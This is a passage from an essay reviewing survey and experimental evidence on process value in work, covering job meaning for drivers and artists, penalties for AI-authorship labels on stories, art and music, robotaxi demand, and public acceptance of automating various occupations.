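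The American Time Use Survey is more useful here because in some years it recorded how people felt during particular activities on a particular day. FlowingData's *Feelings at Work* (2022) compared these feelings during work across occupations. Legal occupations ranked high for stress and sadness and low for happiness and meaning. Construction workers did well on all four measures, as did hairdressers and others in personal care. These are the best figures for the class argument, because anyone guessing from prestige would have ranked lawyers above builders. They also cast doubt on MacIntyre's decision to exclude bricklaying from his practices. They don't directly show how drivers feel, because the American classification groups drivers with warehouse workers. It also groups painters with professional athletes.

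Bryce used the same survey, along with British data, and found that the most meaningful jobs combine professional autonomy with a direct effect on other people in a relationship of trust. By this standard, driving and art probably both include more and less meaningful jobs. A freelance illustrator has plenty of autonomy but rarely meets a reader. A school-bus driver sees the same children every day and is responsible for their safety, but someone else sets the route and timetable. An owner-driver who takes the same patients to hospital each week might have both.

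Bryce also disputes treating turnip planting, an example that goes back to MacIntyre, as work with merely instrumental value. He found that people in agricultural trades consider their work relatively meaningful. This doesn't quite refute MacIntyre, who counted farming as a practice and turnip planting as only a task within it. But it suggests that workers experience the job as a whole, and that an observer who singles out one task may miss what they value.

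Researchers have also asked workers whether their jobs are useful. The anthropologist David Graeber claimed that many people, especially in offices, have jobs so pointless that even they cannot justify them. *‘Bullshit’ After All?* (Walo, 2023) found that workers in the occupations Graeber had named, except law, were more likely to consider their jobs socially useless. Earlier European research gave his claim less support. In one study described by the University of Cambridge, no occupation had a majority who thought their work was not useful. In that study, 7.7% of sales workers said their job was rarely or never useful, compared with 9.7% of refuse collectors, whose work Graeber regarded as essential.

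A city's residents would notice within a week if nobody collected the rubbish, so some of these refuse collectors probably had something other than usefulness in mind. The University of Zurich, where Walo did his research, similarly says that poor working conditions can make a job seem pointless. Low pay and rude customers could have the same effect on drivers.

Perceived usefulness is a poor measure of process value, the value people get from doing the work themselves, because it mostly concerns the outcome. A cab driver who sees her passenger arrive may be sure that her work is useful without caring whether she is the one who does it. A poet may suspect that his work is of no use to anybody and still be miserable if he had to stop.

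### Liking the job and enjoying the hours

Surveys can give opposite impressions of a job depending on whether they ask about the job or about the time spent doing it. In Jacobs's survey, 81% of workers said they were satisfied with their jobs. But in Hoang and Knabe's (2019) study of how British people felt from hour to hour, those with jobs rated working among the least enjoyable things they did. *Quality of work*, a chapter in a textbook on wellbeing, describes this combination of high job satisfaction and low enjoyment as a general pattern.

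Juster's respondents, who rated their jobs above watching television, were probably thinking of the job in general, which might include colleagues, status, a reason to get up, and the pleasure of having finished something. A diary records what a particular afternoon was like. Neither measure quite captures process value, which need not be pleasant at the time. Many novelists complain about writing but would be appalled if someone took it away. In Bryce's results, activities and jobs rank in a markedly different order for pleasure than for meaning, so a survey that measured only enjoyment might find that a driver had a better day than a novelist and miss what the novelist gets from the work.

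The distinction between how pleasant the work is and how good the job is to have also affects what people lose to automation. A machine that takes over someone's whole job removes both the work and everything else the job provides. A machine that takes over one task could make the work more pleasant but the job worse to have, or the reverse. Truckers who resent the robots that load their trailers do not object because they enjoyed the lifting.

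### Who ends up in which job

If a good survey did find that illustrators get more out of their work than taxi drivers do, it might be measuring how freely people had chosen their work. Illustrators often give up better pay to draw, and those who find they don't like it can usually earn more elsewhere, so the ones who remain to answer a survey are mostly people who love drawing. Some people become taxi drivers because they like driving, but many do so because they need money soon and the job is available. In a society that offered drivers more choices, the same survey could have a different result.

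To show that driving offers less than drawing, one would have to show that the same person would get less out of driving. The claim that today's taxi drivers would lose less than today's illustrators is only about those people, however they came to have their jobs. This second claim is more relevant to a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis, and it's much easier to test.

Bryce tries to separate the effect of the job from that of the person by comparing people's working time with the rest of their day. Suppose a driver rates the meaning of her work at 4 out of 6 and of her other activities at 5, while an illustrator rates his at 5 and 6. The illustrator reports more meaning at work, but both find work one point less meaningful than the rest of their day, so he may just be someone who gives high scores. The method corrects for this tendency to find everything meaningful. However, people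 who love drawing and are bored by cars are the ones who become illustrators, and the method cannot correct for that kind of fit because it assumes that the gap in meaning between a given job and other activities is the same for everyone.

People also get used to poor jobs. A driver who has given up hoping for interesting work may call himself satisfied, and sceptics could dismiss much of the evidence in favour of driving for this reason. Jacobs raises a related possibility, that people in routine or insecure jobs start to care mainly about pay as self-defence. If so, some of the workers he classed as transactional would be describing what they had learned to expect from their jobs.

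Both effects are plausible, but it would be unfair to apply them only to drivers. Artists have at least as much reason to deceive themselves. Someone who has spent fifteen years earning very little from painting needs to believe that painting is worth it. A sceptic who treats a driver's contentment as resignation but a painter's as insight is assuming the difference that the evidence was supposed to establish. Schneider's bored workers who quit are valuable evidence because actions are harder to explain away than statements. It would be useful to know how many drivers leave for reasons other than pay, and how many would come back.

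### What would settle it

There is little evidence that drivers get less from their work than artists do, though this does not show that they get as much. The strongest evidence is that workers in arts and media are reluctant to hand over their tasks, but nobody asked drivers how they felt about handing over driving.

A survey comparing drivers with illustrators would not have to be very large. If 17% of drivers refused to give up their work at any price offered, the same share as manual and service workers in Jacobs's survey, and 27% of illustrators refused, a sample of about 270 from each trade would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. General surveys rarely include 270 illustrators, so researchers would have to recruit them specially. They would also need to separate groups that have little in common, such as app drivers and truckers who own their trucks, or illustrators who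 work to a tight brief and painters who choose their own subjects.

The wording of the question would matter more than the sample size, because the amount of money workers would accept to leave a job also depends on what they could still do without it. An illustrator who loses her job can keep drawing at home, but a taxi driver can't realistically keep driving passengers for free. So she might accept less money to leave than he would, even if drawing means more to her than driving does to him. To compare the activities themselves, researchers would have to ask what workers would accept to give up drawing or driving altogether, if their pay, colleagues and free time stayed the same.

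Researchers should also ask about one task at a time. A trucker could say separately whether she would hand over motorway driving, reversing, choosing the route and loading, and an illustrator could do the same for the first sketch, the colouring and the invoices. Participants could record in diaries how each task felt at the time and whether it seemed worth doing. Following the same people for several years would help researchers account for selection and adaptation, particularly if some participants moved from one trade to the other. A fair number of people probably drive for Uber in the evenings and paint during the day, and they could say from experience which they would miss.

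## Whether people care who did the work when the result is the same

Whatever illustrators and taxi drivers get out of their work, their customers may not care who does it. This is easier to study than what workers lose, because researchers can hold the product fixed and change only what they tell people about its maker. They might show everyone the same poem, tell half of them that a poet wrote it and the other half that a program did, and compare the ratings:

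label effect = average rating with a human label − average rating with an AI label

If readers judge a poem the same way whether it is labeled as written by a person or by a program, they seem to care only about the poem. If the label changes their judgment, the words can't explain the difference, because they are identical. Some of the difference may be process value, but the label can also change what readers believe about the product. A reader who hears that a program wrote a story in seconds may suspect flaws she hasn't noticed, which is a doubt about the outcome.

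### Effort, originals and human labour

In 2004, long before language models could write, Kruger and colleagues ran similar experiments. They gave people a poem and said the poet had spent either 4 or 18 hours on it. People who were told 18 hours thought the poem was better, and an experiment with paintings had a similar result. People also relied more on the stated hours when a poor-quality image made an object hard to judge. Kruger and colleagues called this use of effort as a clue to quality the effort heuristic. Because people are using effort to judge the outcome, this part of a label's effect isn't value placed on the process itself.

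Newman and Bloom (2012) asked people to imagine an exact duplicate of an object. The duplicate's value fell much further below the original's for a painting than for something like a piece of furniture. They concluded that people value an original painting partly as a unique creative act, much as Dutton's theory of art as performance predicts, and partly because the artist physically touched it.

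Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2021) found that people prefer human to robotic labour more strongly for goods they use to express who they are, apparently because they associate human labour with uniqueness. A picture on the living-room wall is such a good, but a ride to the airport usually isn't. If the finding carries over to services, people should care more about who painted the picture than about who drove the car.

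### Stories with an AI label

The largest set of experiments on labeling work as AI-made is about creative writing. Between March 2023 and June 2024, Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,000 participants, mostly using stories and poems written by ChatGPT. According to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, learning that AI was involved lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%. That would lower a story's rating from 5 out of 7 to about 4.7.

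Attempts to change the size of the penalty mostly failed. Asking people to judge a story's coherence instead of its artistry made no clear difference. In one experiment, readers were harsher when the AI had a name, a gender and a picture, but two repeats with about 900 people each did not reproduce this result.

Another experiment used prize-winning stories by human writers. Readers lowered their ratings by almost exactly the same amount whether they were told that a person had written the story with an AI model or that the model had written it alone. If readers simply gave credit for human work, they should have lowered their ratings less when told that a person had done some of the writing.

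*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable penalty for labeling a story as AI-written. Each of 254 Americans read one of two very short stories by Anthropic's model Claude, with the author named as Claude, as a fictitious American writer, or not at all. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. None of these differences was statistically significant.

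This is consistent with the larger study, since a gap of 0.20 points is about 4%, fairly close to 6.2%. An experiment would need roughly 370 people for each label to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6.2% drop, and Todasco and Cesare had about 80. Their result is good evidence against a large penalty but very weak evidence against a small one.

Readers also estimated how long the author had spent on the story. The typical estimate was 148 minutes with the human label and 6 minutes with the AI label. People who guessed a longer time tended to enjoy the story more, even among those who believed Claude had written it, but the overall correlation was only 0.29. If ratings depended heavily on perceived effort, such a large drop in estimated time should have changed them by more than a fifth of a point.

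### Pictures and music

*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025) combined the results of dozens of experiments. Telling people that AI was involved had a small negative effect on feelings such as liking and on judgments of beauty (94 effect sizes from 27 studies). It had a moderate effect on judgments of meaning, such as how profound or creative a work seems (49 effect sizes from 26 studies). The effect on ratings of basic visual qualities such as colour was also small, but only six studies measured it.

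The results varied a lot between studies. Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep*, reports that the penalty was stronger among older people, and stronger online than in laboratories or galleries. De Rooij told Dolan that it nearly disappears in some settings. He also thinks many experiments exaggerate the penalty by presenting AI as an independent artist, when artists mostly use it as a material. His explanation is plausible for pictures, but the prize-winning stories did no better when a human author had used AI as a tool.

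Other information about a painting can matter more than who made it. In *Where does the bias begin?*, people rated paintings labelled as AI-made 4.67 for interest and those labelled as human-made 4.90. Adding cues to a painting's meaning raised interest by 0.56, more than twice the effect of the label, and reduced the gap in liking between the two labels.

Results for music are the least consistent. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of how listeners respond to music that is by AI or that they believe is by AI. The most useful studies played the same recording with different labels saying who made it.

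| Music | Listeners | What the AI label did |
|---|---|---|
| Classical piano performances | 120 | Lowered liking, quality and engagement |
| Classical and electronic excerpts by human composers | 136 to 399 in each of five experiments | Lowered liking for classical music, with little or no effect on some electronic music |
| Instrumental pieces, some human and some AI | 300 | Reduced the number of stories listeners imagined, whoever had composed the piece |
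| Pop songs by AI | 64 | No general penalty, and slightly more positive emotion |

The difference between classical and electronic music suggests that people mind a machine less where they already expect one. He and Sun call this interpretation provisional because the experiments did not measure listeners' expectations directly. They also describe experiments in which people said they would resist AI music but objected less after hearing some, though they remained reluctant to share or recommend it.

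### What people like when nobody tells them

To learn whether people prefer what humans make, researchers have to compare human and machine work without saying which is which, which label experiments don't do. Van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025) did this with pairs of pictures in *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, and people significantly preferred the machine-made ones. A separate group could identify the machine-made picture more often than chance, so people preferred these pictures despite visible differences.

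The largest test of this kind began in 2024, when the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures, 26 of them by AI, and asked readers which ones a human had made. The median reader got 60% right. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of 9,152 people who had also named a favourite. AI had made 55.6% of the favourites, slightly more than its 52% share of the pictures. The blogger had chosen well-regarded human works and left out AI pictures with obvious faults, so the pictures were not a fair sample of either kind of art.

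People tended to think that a human had made the picture they liked best. They judged their own favourite to be human work 76.6% of the time, while other people judged the same pictures to be human work 54.6% of the time. The pattern held for all 50 pictures and was about as strong for AI favourites as for human ones. People may enjoy a picture more when they believe a person painted it, or they may take their enjoyment as a sign that a person did, but Chen and colleagues cannot distinguish between these explanations.

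Among readers with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, and four out of five of those who did thought a human had made it. Their objection evidently wasn't to how the pictures looked. They might have changed their minds on learning the truth, as Dutton's listener Smith did about the Liszt recording. The blog did not test this, but Chen and colleagues cite another experiment in which people lowered their rating of an image after learning that AI had made it.

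For poetry, one can compare the effect of the label with the difference between the poems themselves. Chen and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Porter and Machery with five poems by ChatGPT and five by poets including Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson. Readers who did not know the authors gave the machine's poems 5.30 out of 7 and the poets' 4.18. In other groups, readers rated the same ten poems 0.81 points higher when the researchers named a poet as the author than when they named an AI program. If the two effects simply add up, honest labels would leave the machine's poems ahead:

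(5.30 − 4.18) − 0.81 = 0.31

This estimate is rough because part of the 0.81 may be respect for a famous name. But it illustrates how somebody can value a human author and still prefer the machine's poem. It also gives sellers a motive to hide who made something. Research on news has found a similar conflict. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, cites earlier research in which readers found computer-written news more credible when they didn't know its source, but rated articles more favourably when told that a human had written them.

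### How much of the penalty is process value

Most of these experiments record what people say after seeing a work. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that such answers can't show whether a label changed what people saw or only what they were willing to say. The lower ratings for colour in De Rooij's analysis, for example, could mean that viewers who disapprove of AI art saw duller colours, or that they saw the same colours and didn't want to praise them.

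People who mark down an AI story may also be thinking of writers who have lost work, or of authors whose books the AI company used without permission. These are reasons to dislike the story's origin, but they are different from process value, which is valuing the fact that a person wrote it. In the experiments by Raj, Berg and Seamans, the best predictor of the penalty was how authentic the writing seemed. Authenticity is close to process value, though a single rating could cover several of these objections.

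Suspicion matters too. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes the "Replicant Effect", in which people distrust text that seems machine-written only when they believe they are looking at a mix of human and machine writing. The original experiment used Airbnb host profiles that were all written by humans. If people simply valued human authorship, they should also have trusted the profiles less when they believed a machine had written all of them. They may have been bothered by the chance that somebody was passing off a machine's words as their own.

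Prices would be better evidence than ratings, but few good studies have tested what people will pay. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, but they didn't have to spend any money to say so. In one of the creative writing experiments, 864 participants could give up a 10-cent bonus to read another sample, and the AI label had no detectable effect on whether they did. However, ten cents is very little money, and the label in that experiment also had little effect on ratings unless the AI had a human name and face. The evidence supports a small average preference for a human maker but gives little indication of how much more people would pay for one.

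### A taxi with nobody at the wheel

At first sight, people seem to care who drives them at least as much as who makes their art. On 29 August 2025, YouGov asked 1,002 American adults which taxi they would choose if price and convenience were the same, and 78% chose a human driver while 9% chose a driverless car. The 78% is close to the 72.9% who said they would pay more for human-made work. If both figures measured how much people care who does the work when the result is the same, they would seriously weaken the usual contrast between driving and art.

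Neither figure measures how strongly people feel, though. Someone who would pay an extra cent for a human driver and someone who would pay an extra $20 count equally in the 78%. When everything else is the same, even a slight preference decides the choice. This could explain why 78% of people choose a human driver while an AI label lowers a story's rating by only 6%.

The taxi question also did not fully hold the result fixed. It specified equal price and convenience but not equal safety, and 53% of the same people said they would not feel comfortable in a driverless taxi under any circumstances. The following month, YouGov's *Driverless Cars* asked 1,164 Americans which was safer to ride in at present, and 70% chose a car driven by an average person, while 7% chose a driverless car. Different people answered the two surveys, but the figures are similar enough that fear of crashes could account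 for most of the preference for a human driver.

If Waymo's crash record is a good guide, many people who fear that robotaxis will crash are mistaken about the ones now on the road. But their fear is still a concern about the outcome. Readers in a label experiment have no comparable worry, because a poem cannot injure them and they have already read all of it, while a passenger has to get into the car before she knows how the ride will turn out.

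The September survey also asked about the disadvantages of having no driver, and respondents could choose as many as they liked. Technical malfunctions (65%) and difficulty with unexpected situations (59%) are concerns about outcomes, and the lack of human assistance (51%) mostly is too. The loss of drivers' jobs (60%) is an objection about income. Only 25% chose the lack of social interaction, the listed reason closest to process value for the passenger. The list did not include simply wanting a person to do the work, so these answers may miss some process value.

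People who have ridden in a driverless car are much less wary of them. *America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, reports a 2026 survey of 8,567 Americans in which 72% of those who had ridden in one said they would feel comfortable riding in one alone, compared with 21% of those who hadn't. If people were wary mainly because they wanted a human driver, a ride without one probably wouldn't reassure them. But people who were already comfortable with driverless cars were probably the first to try them. In a better poll, respondents would be told that driverless and human-driven taxis crash equally often, then asked how much extra they would pay for the one they preferred.

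### What riders pay and choose

Some passengers have paid more to ride without a driver. In June 2025, Automotive World published figures from Obi, an app that compares ride prices. On average, a Waymo cost 41% more than a Lyft and 31% more than an Uber, and it took the longest to arrive. At the busiest times, according to CleanTechnica, a Waymo cost about $11 more than a Lyft and $9.50 more than an Uber. Even so, 70% of people who had used Waymo preferred it to the other two.

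The price gap has since shrunk. Obi put it at 12% to 27% in January 2026, after Waymo's prices fell and Uber's and Lyft's rose. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) reports that the analysis used data from nearly 95,000 rides in and around San Francisco and a survey of 2,002 consumers. Respondents were willing to pay more for the novelty of a robotaxi.

For passengers who tip, the remaining gap may be close to nothing. Take an Uber ride that costs $20, with a 20% tip:

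Uber with tip: $20 × 1.20 = $24.00

Waymo: $20 × 1.12 = $22.40 to $20 × 1.27 = $25.40

In YouGov's September survey, the most commonly chosen advantage of driverless taxis was not having to tip (46%). Passengers who never tip pay the whole premium for a driverless taxi, so they must think the ride is worth it.

Waymo seems to expect some regular riders to stay, which they would be less likely to do if novelty were the main attraction. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders* that subscribers get priority when cars are scarce, free cancellations and 10% of their spending back as credit. The credit alone would cover the fee for someone who spends about $300 a month. The offer, which began by invitation in three areas, shows which riders Waymo hopes to keep but not how many have agreed to pay. Waymo's rival Zoox might also charge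 more than Uber, according to Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026).

The best evidence about behaviour comes from a ride-hailing company in Asia. *Beyond Automation* (Shen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) studied customers who requested both a robotaxi and an ordinary car and got whichever was available. Because passengers did not choose between them, this was somewhat like a random experiment. After a robotaxi ride, customers took 23.2% more rides a week with the company. They also took 10.2% more ordinary rides booked without requesting a robotaxi.

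Some of the increase came from customers who had been using rival apps, and their rides fell in districts without robotaxis. Everyone in the comparison had also been willing to try a robotaxi. But passengers who badly missed having a driver would hardly have come back more often, and passengers who were delighted to be rid of drivers would not have booked more rides with them. These customers seem to have cared mainly about getting around.

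American receipts support the same conclusion, though the sample is small. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* compared 268 Uber customers who had started using Waymo with 9,493 in the same markets who had never tried it. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the Waymo users took 11.0% more rides overall, while the others took fewer. Both groups reduced their Uber trips at nearly the same rate, so the Waymo users seem to have added robotaxi rides without giving up human drivers any faster than the others did.

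This is consistent with the poll. About 7% of American adults had ridden in a self-driving car by early 2026, so nearly all of them could have come from the 9% who preferred a driverless taxi. A company with a few thousand cars can fill them, and charge extra, even if most people would never ride in one. The high fares show that some passengers place little or no value on a human driver, but they don't explain why other people keep taking Uber. Those people might be afraid of driverless cars, might like having a driver, or might want the cheaper ride.

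### Passengers who prefer to have no driver

For some passengers, the driver's presence makes the ride worse, even if the fare and the quality of the driving are the same. In YouGov's September survey, 36% counted the lack of social interaction as an advantage of driverless taxis, while 25% counted it as a disadvantage. More privacy appealed to 27%.

Some Uber and Lyft passengers would pay to avoid talking with their driver, which is hard on the drivers who valued the conversation. Illustrators rarely have this problem, because their readers don't have to spend time with them.

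Safety can also be a reason to avoid drivers. In the same survey, 30% saw a lower risk of harm from a human driver as an advantage of driverless cars, and 26% saw a lower chance of discrimination as one. A woman going home alone at night may reasonably worry more about a stranger who controls the doors and learns her address than about a software fault. Like the fear of crashes, this is a concern about the outcome, but it is a reason to prefer the driverless car.

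In the survey, 70% of women said they would feel unsafe as a passenger in a driverless car, compared with 59% of men, so we can't assume that most women prefer robotaxis. Some women may be afraid of both robotaxis and human drivers, and choose whichever frightens them less on a particular night.

Passengers may also want protection from one another, as the American drivers suggested. Batur and Pendyala found that 24.7% of Americans would feel comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car, but only 16.1% would feel comfortable sharing one with strangers. The gap may reflect a dislike of sharing any car, but people who are happy to ride alone without a driver may also want somebody in charge when a stranger gets in.

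## Whether public opposition fades as machines improve

If the usual contrast between driving and art is right, opposition to robotaxis should fade as the cars improve, while opposition to machine-made art should last. Refusing to ride in a robotaxi for fear of a crash is a performance-based objection, which a safer car would resolve. Someone who wants her pictures painted by a person has a principle-based objection, and she can keep it however well machines learn to paint.

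Researchers can ask people to imagine better machines, which gives some evidence on whether opposition will fade when those machines arrive. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School did this for 940 occupations in a working paper, *Performance or Principle*, published in October 2025.

### Giving jobs to a better machine

Friis and Riley surveyed 2,357 American adults, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Each person read the official descriptions of ten randomly chosen occupations. As Downes, Cranefield and Wu explain in *Morally Repugnant AI?* (2026), people first said whether AI, with its current abilities, should help workers with the core tasks of each job, and whether it should take over those tasks completely. They then answered again, imagining an AI that did those tasks better than people and at a much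 lower cost.

Most raters supported automation in 30.0% of the occupations with current AI, and in 58.3% with better and cheaper AI. People were much happier for AI to help workers than to replace them. Allwork.Space (2026) reports roughly 94% support for AI as a helper, even with current systems.

Friis and Riley conclude that resistance in most occupations comes from doubts about performance, which will fade. Their figures support this only partly. At first, 70% of occupations lacked a majority for automation. If no occupation lost its majority when the AI improved, the share of these that gained one is

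(58.3 − 30.0) / (100 − 30.0) ≈ 0.40

People still did not want to automate about 60% of the occupations they had not wanted automated at first, even with a machine that was better and cheaper. Support for automating many of these occupations may have grown without reaching 50%.

Friis and Riley class about 12% of all occupations as morally off limits. That leaves roughly 30% in which most people would not hand the job to a superior machine but did not clearly think it wrong. Some raters may have doubted that such a machine was possible. Others may have been thinking of the workers or mildly preferred dealing with a person. The hypothetical AI was both better and cheaper, so nobody can tell which difference changed people's minds. Because the same people answered both versions, some may also have guessed that the researchers expected a different answer the second time.

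The percentages count occupations rather than workers, so "30% of occupations" does not mean 30% of jobs. Childcare and biostatistics carry the same weight, although far more people work in childcare.

### The jobs people want to keep human

Friis and Riley identified the off-limits occupations using seven questions about whether using AI in the job would be wrong in itself. For example, they asked people whether machines should be kept out of the job however good AI gets, and whether they would feel betrayed on finding out that somebody was using AI in it. The average of the seven answers is a repugnance score from 1 to 7. The blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) gives the highest and lowest scores.

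| Highest scores | Score | Lowest scores | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

An occupation counted as morally repugnant to automate only if the 95% confidence interval around its score lay entirely above 4, the middle of the scale. This rule is demanding because each occupation had only about 25 raters. If their scores had a standard deviation of 1.5, the interval would extend about 0.6 either side of the average, so an occupation would need a score of about 4.6 to count as repugnant. A larger survey would have narrower intervals and would probably classify more than 12% of occupations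 as repugnant. It would also move some occupations from ambivalent to permissible.

The high scores do not all have the same explanation. Athletes are the clearest case of process value. A machine that covers 100 metres in five seconds is no substitute for a sprinter, because people value the running itself. Clergy are more complicated, because a believer may doubt that a machine can give a blessing at all, and would then reject the survey's assumption that it could do the job better.

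Parents may want a person to look after their children because they want the children to be loved. They may also fear that a child brought up by a machine will turn out badly, which is a worry about the outcome. The survey described an AI that would outperform people at the core tasks, but a parent could reasonably doubt that this covered how the child would feel at thirty.

With judges, the issue is mostly authority. A man who loses his disability benefit may want a person to have made the decision, so that somebody has to answer for it, even if he doesn't think judging is rewarding work or admire the skill behind the ruling. Fraud examiners are a similar case. The Harvard Business School AI Institute lists them among the jobs in which capable AI would meet moral resistance. People probably object because fraud examiners accuse others of crimes, not because they value the craft.

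A principle-based objection is one that people would still hold if the machine were better and cheaper. Process value is one reason for such an objection, and care and authority are others. A high repugnance score means that people want a person in the job, but not necessarily that they value the activity for itself.

Art is among the jobs people most want humans to keep doing, according to Allwork.Space, alongside childcare, ministry and funeral work. The usual contrast between driving and art or scholarship predicts this result for art, but it fits scholarship less well. Biostatisticians do research, often on whether treatments work, yet they rank in the bottom five on the same list, with file clerks. The public may see biostatisticians simply as people who supply answers. People might feel differently about historians or philosophers, whose answers have fewer obvious uses.

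People who do creative and scholarly work seem to accept AI for some of their tasks but not others. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they would give to generative AI and why. One academic would use it to get the key points for a lecture but not to write the whole lecture, because "that wouldn't be my contribution". A marketing worker would use it to extend an existing promotional image, but thought that making an entire show poster with it was "taking away the integrity of art itself". A survey that asks about whole occupations cannot capture these distinctions, though the large gap between support for AI helping workers and support for AI replacing them is consistent with them.

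Friis and Riley found that the occupations the public resists automating tend to pay more and disproportionately employ white workers and women. They warn that this resistance could worsen economic and racial inequality while partly reducing inequality between men and women. Their findings give some support to the argument that the contrast between driving and art reflects social class. But at the extremes, resistance does not follow pay very closely. American childcare workers earn very little and have the second-highest resistance score, while biostatisticians are well paid and have one of the lowest. A preference for care and personal contact explains these two cases better than respect for high-status jobs does.

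### Opposition that ignores consequences

Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues asked opponents of AI whether good results would change their minds. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, they report that between 6% and 44% of Americans in representative samples opposed AI outright, depending on its use. Most of these opponents showed "consequence insensitivity", meaning they would still object if the AI turned out to be beneficial. Most also objected to even small amounts of it and thought it wrong in every society. Psychologists treat such answers as signs of moral conviction rather than a calculation of costs and benefits.

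An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* covered four uses of AI. In three of them (art, companionship and legal work), most opponents disregarded risks and benefits. People who oppose AI art are therefore unlikely to change their minds when the pictures improve. This fits the blind comparisons, in which many people with a low opinion of AI art unknowingly chose an AI picture as their favourite.

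These convictions also predict behaviour. The researchers contacted some of the same people again 75 or 573 days later and gave them a task in which using AI would have benefited them. People used AI 42% less for each standard deviation by which they had moralised it more. This is impressive after as long as 573 days, though people who disapprove of AI probably also have less practice with it and may have expected less help from it.

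People who moralised AI usually gave practical reasons for opposing it. This complicates any poll that asks people why they dislike robotaxis, because someone who answers "malfunctions" might still object once the malfunctions stop. The researchers take this as a sign that the moral reaction comes first and the reasons come later. Their evidence for that order is weaker than their evidence that the moral reaction exists. Someone who thinks child labour is wrong can also object that it keeps children out of school, without having come up with that reason to justify the moral view.

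The study also found that a single general attitude explained people's views of different uses of AI better than a separate attitude to each use. This is compatible with Friis and Riley's results, in which people viewed AI very differently in the jobs of clergy and file clerk. Some people may dislike AI in every job more than their neighbours do, while everybody dislikes it more in a church than in a filing room.

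In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Oldemburgo de Mello has since asked whether it is reasonable to put AI beyond negotiation. Her supervisor, Michael Inzlicht, writes in an introduction that people who moralise AI are a loud minority. He says she accepts that their position could be reasonable but questions whether it is, given what we know about AI and about how moralising works.

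Whether opposition fades as machines improve probably depends on what people object to. Someone whose friend gives them a machine-made portrait for their birthday can reasonably ignore how good it is, but ignoring consequences is much harder to defend when they are road deaths.

### Why driverless cars seem unacceptable

Opponents of driverless cars mostly do consider consequences. The best evidence comes from *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), which reports a survey of 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI. Each person rated 12 of the uses from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable) and marked whether each was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it reduced accountability.

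| Use of AI | Acceptability | Risky | Beneficial | Dishonest | Unnatural | Reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug discovery | 4.89 | 42% | 57% | 11% | 14% | 29% |
| Driving a car with nobody aboard | 3.43 | 94% | 35% | 3% | 28% | 38% |
| Choosing one's thesis topic | 2.99 | 39% | 33% | 61% | 13% | 54% |
| Flying passenger planes without pilots | 1.94 | 93% | 24% | 24% | 58% | 51% |
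| Caring for children | 1.89 | 86% | 15% | 11% | 78% | 47% |
| Criminal sentencing without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 20% | 39% | 50% | 62% |

Nearly everyone thought a driverless car was risky, but few thought it unnatural and almost nobody thought it dishonest. People considered a robot that cares for children slightly less risky than the car but far less acceptable, and 78% called it unnatural. A student who lets a machine choose her thesis topic endangers nobody, but she takes credit for a decision she did not make. People also found this less acceptable than the car, mainly, it seems, because they considered it dishonest.

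People again judged the two entries on research differently. They accepted AI in drug discovery, where the result matters most, and disliked it in a thesis, which is supposed to show what the student can do.

The five qualities together predicted 91% of the variation in average acceptability among the 100 uses. Risk and benefit alone predicted 70%, so people were weighing more than risks and benefits. Some of this accuracy may be circular, because a person who dislikes a use of AI is more likely to describe it unfavorably. When Eriksson and colleagues gave equal weight to the perceptions of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, the qualities still predicted 47%.

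For personal uses of AI, the group that includes driverless cars, the fitted equation is

acceptability = 3.90 − 1.04 × risk + 2.72 × benefit − 1.16 × dishonesty − 1.59 × unnaturalness − 0.11 × reduced accountability

where each quality is the share of people who ticked it. For the driverless car this gives 3.35, close to the actual 3.43. Suppose the share who called the car risky fell from 94% to 35%. Its rating would rise by

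1.04 × (0.94 − 0.35) ≈ 0.61

to 4.04, just above the neutral point of 4. The same fall in perceived risk, to 35%, would raise the childcare robot from 1.89 to only 2.42. If the share who saw a benefit in driverless cars also doubled to 70%, the car would gain another 0.95 and reach about 5, similar to drug discovery.

The equation describes how ratings differ between uses of AI, so it cannot show how the rating of one use would change if opinions of it changed. Still, it suggests that safety alone would leave the public neutral about driverless cars, and that people would also have to see their benefits to support them. These two changes would probably go together, since preventing crashes is one of the main benefits.

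The low rating for pilotless planes suggests that people don't judge all automated transport alike. People thought pilotless planes and driverless cars were about equally risky, but twice as many called the planes unnatural. Perhaps passengers want a pilot on board who shares their risk of dying in a crash.

### Riders and everyone else

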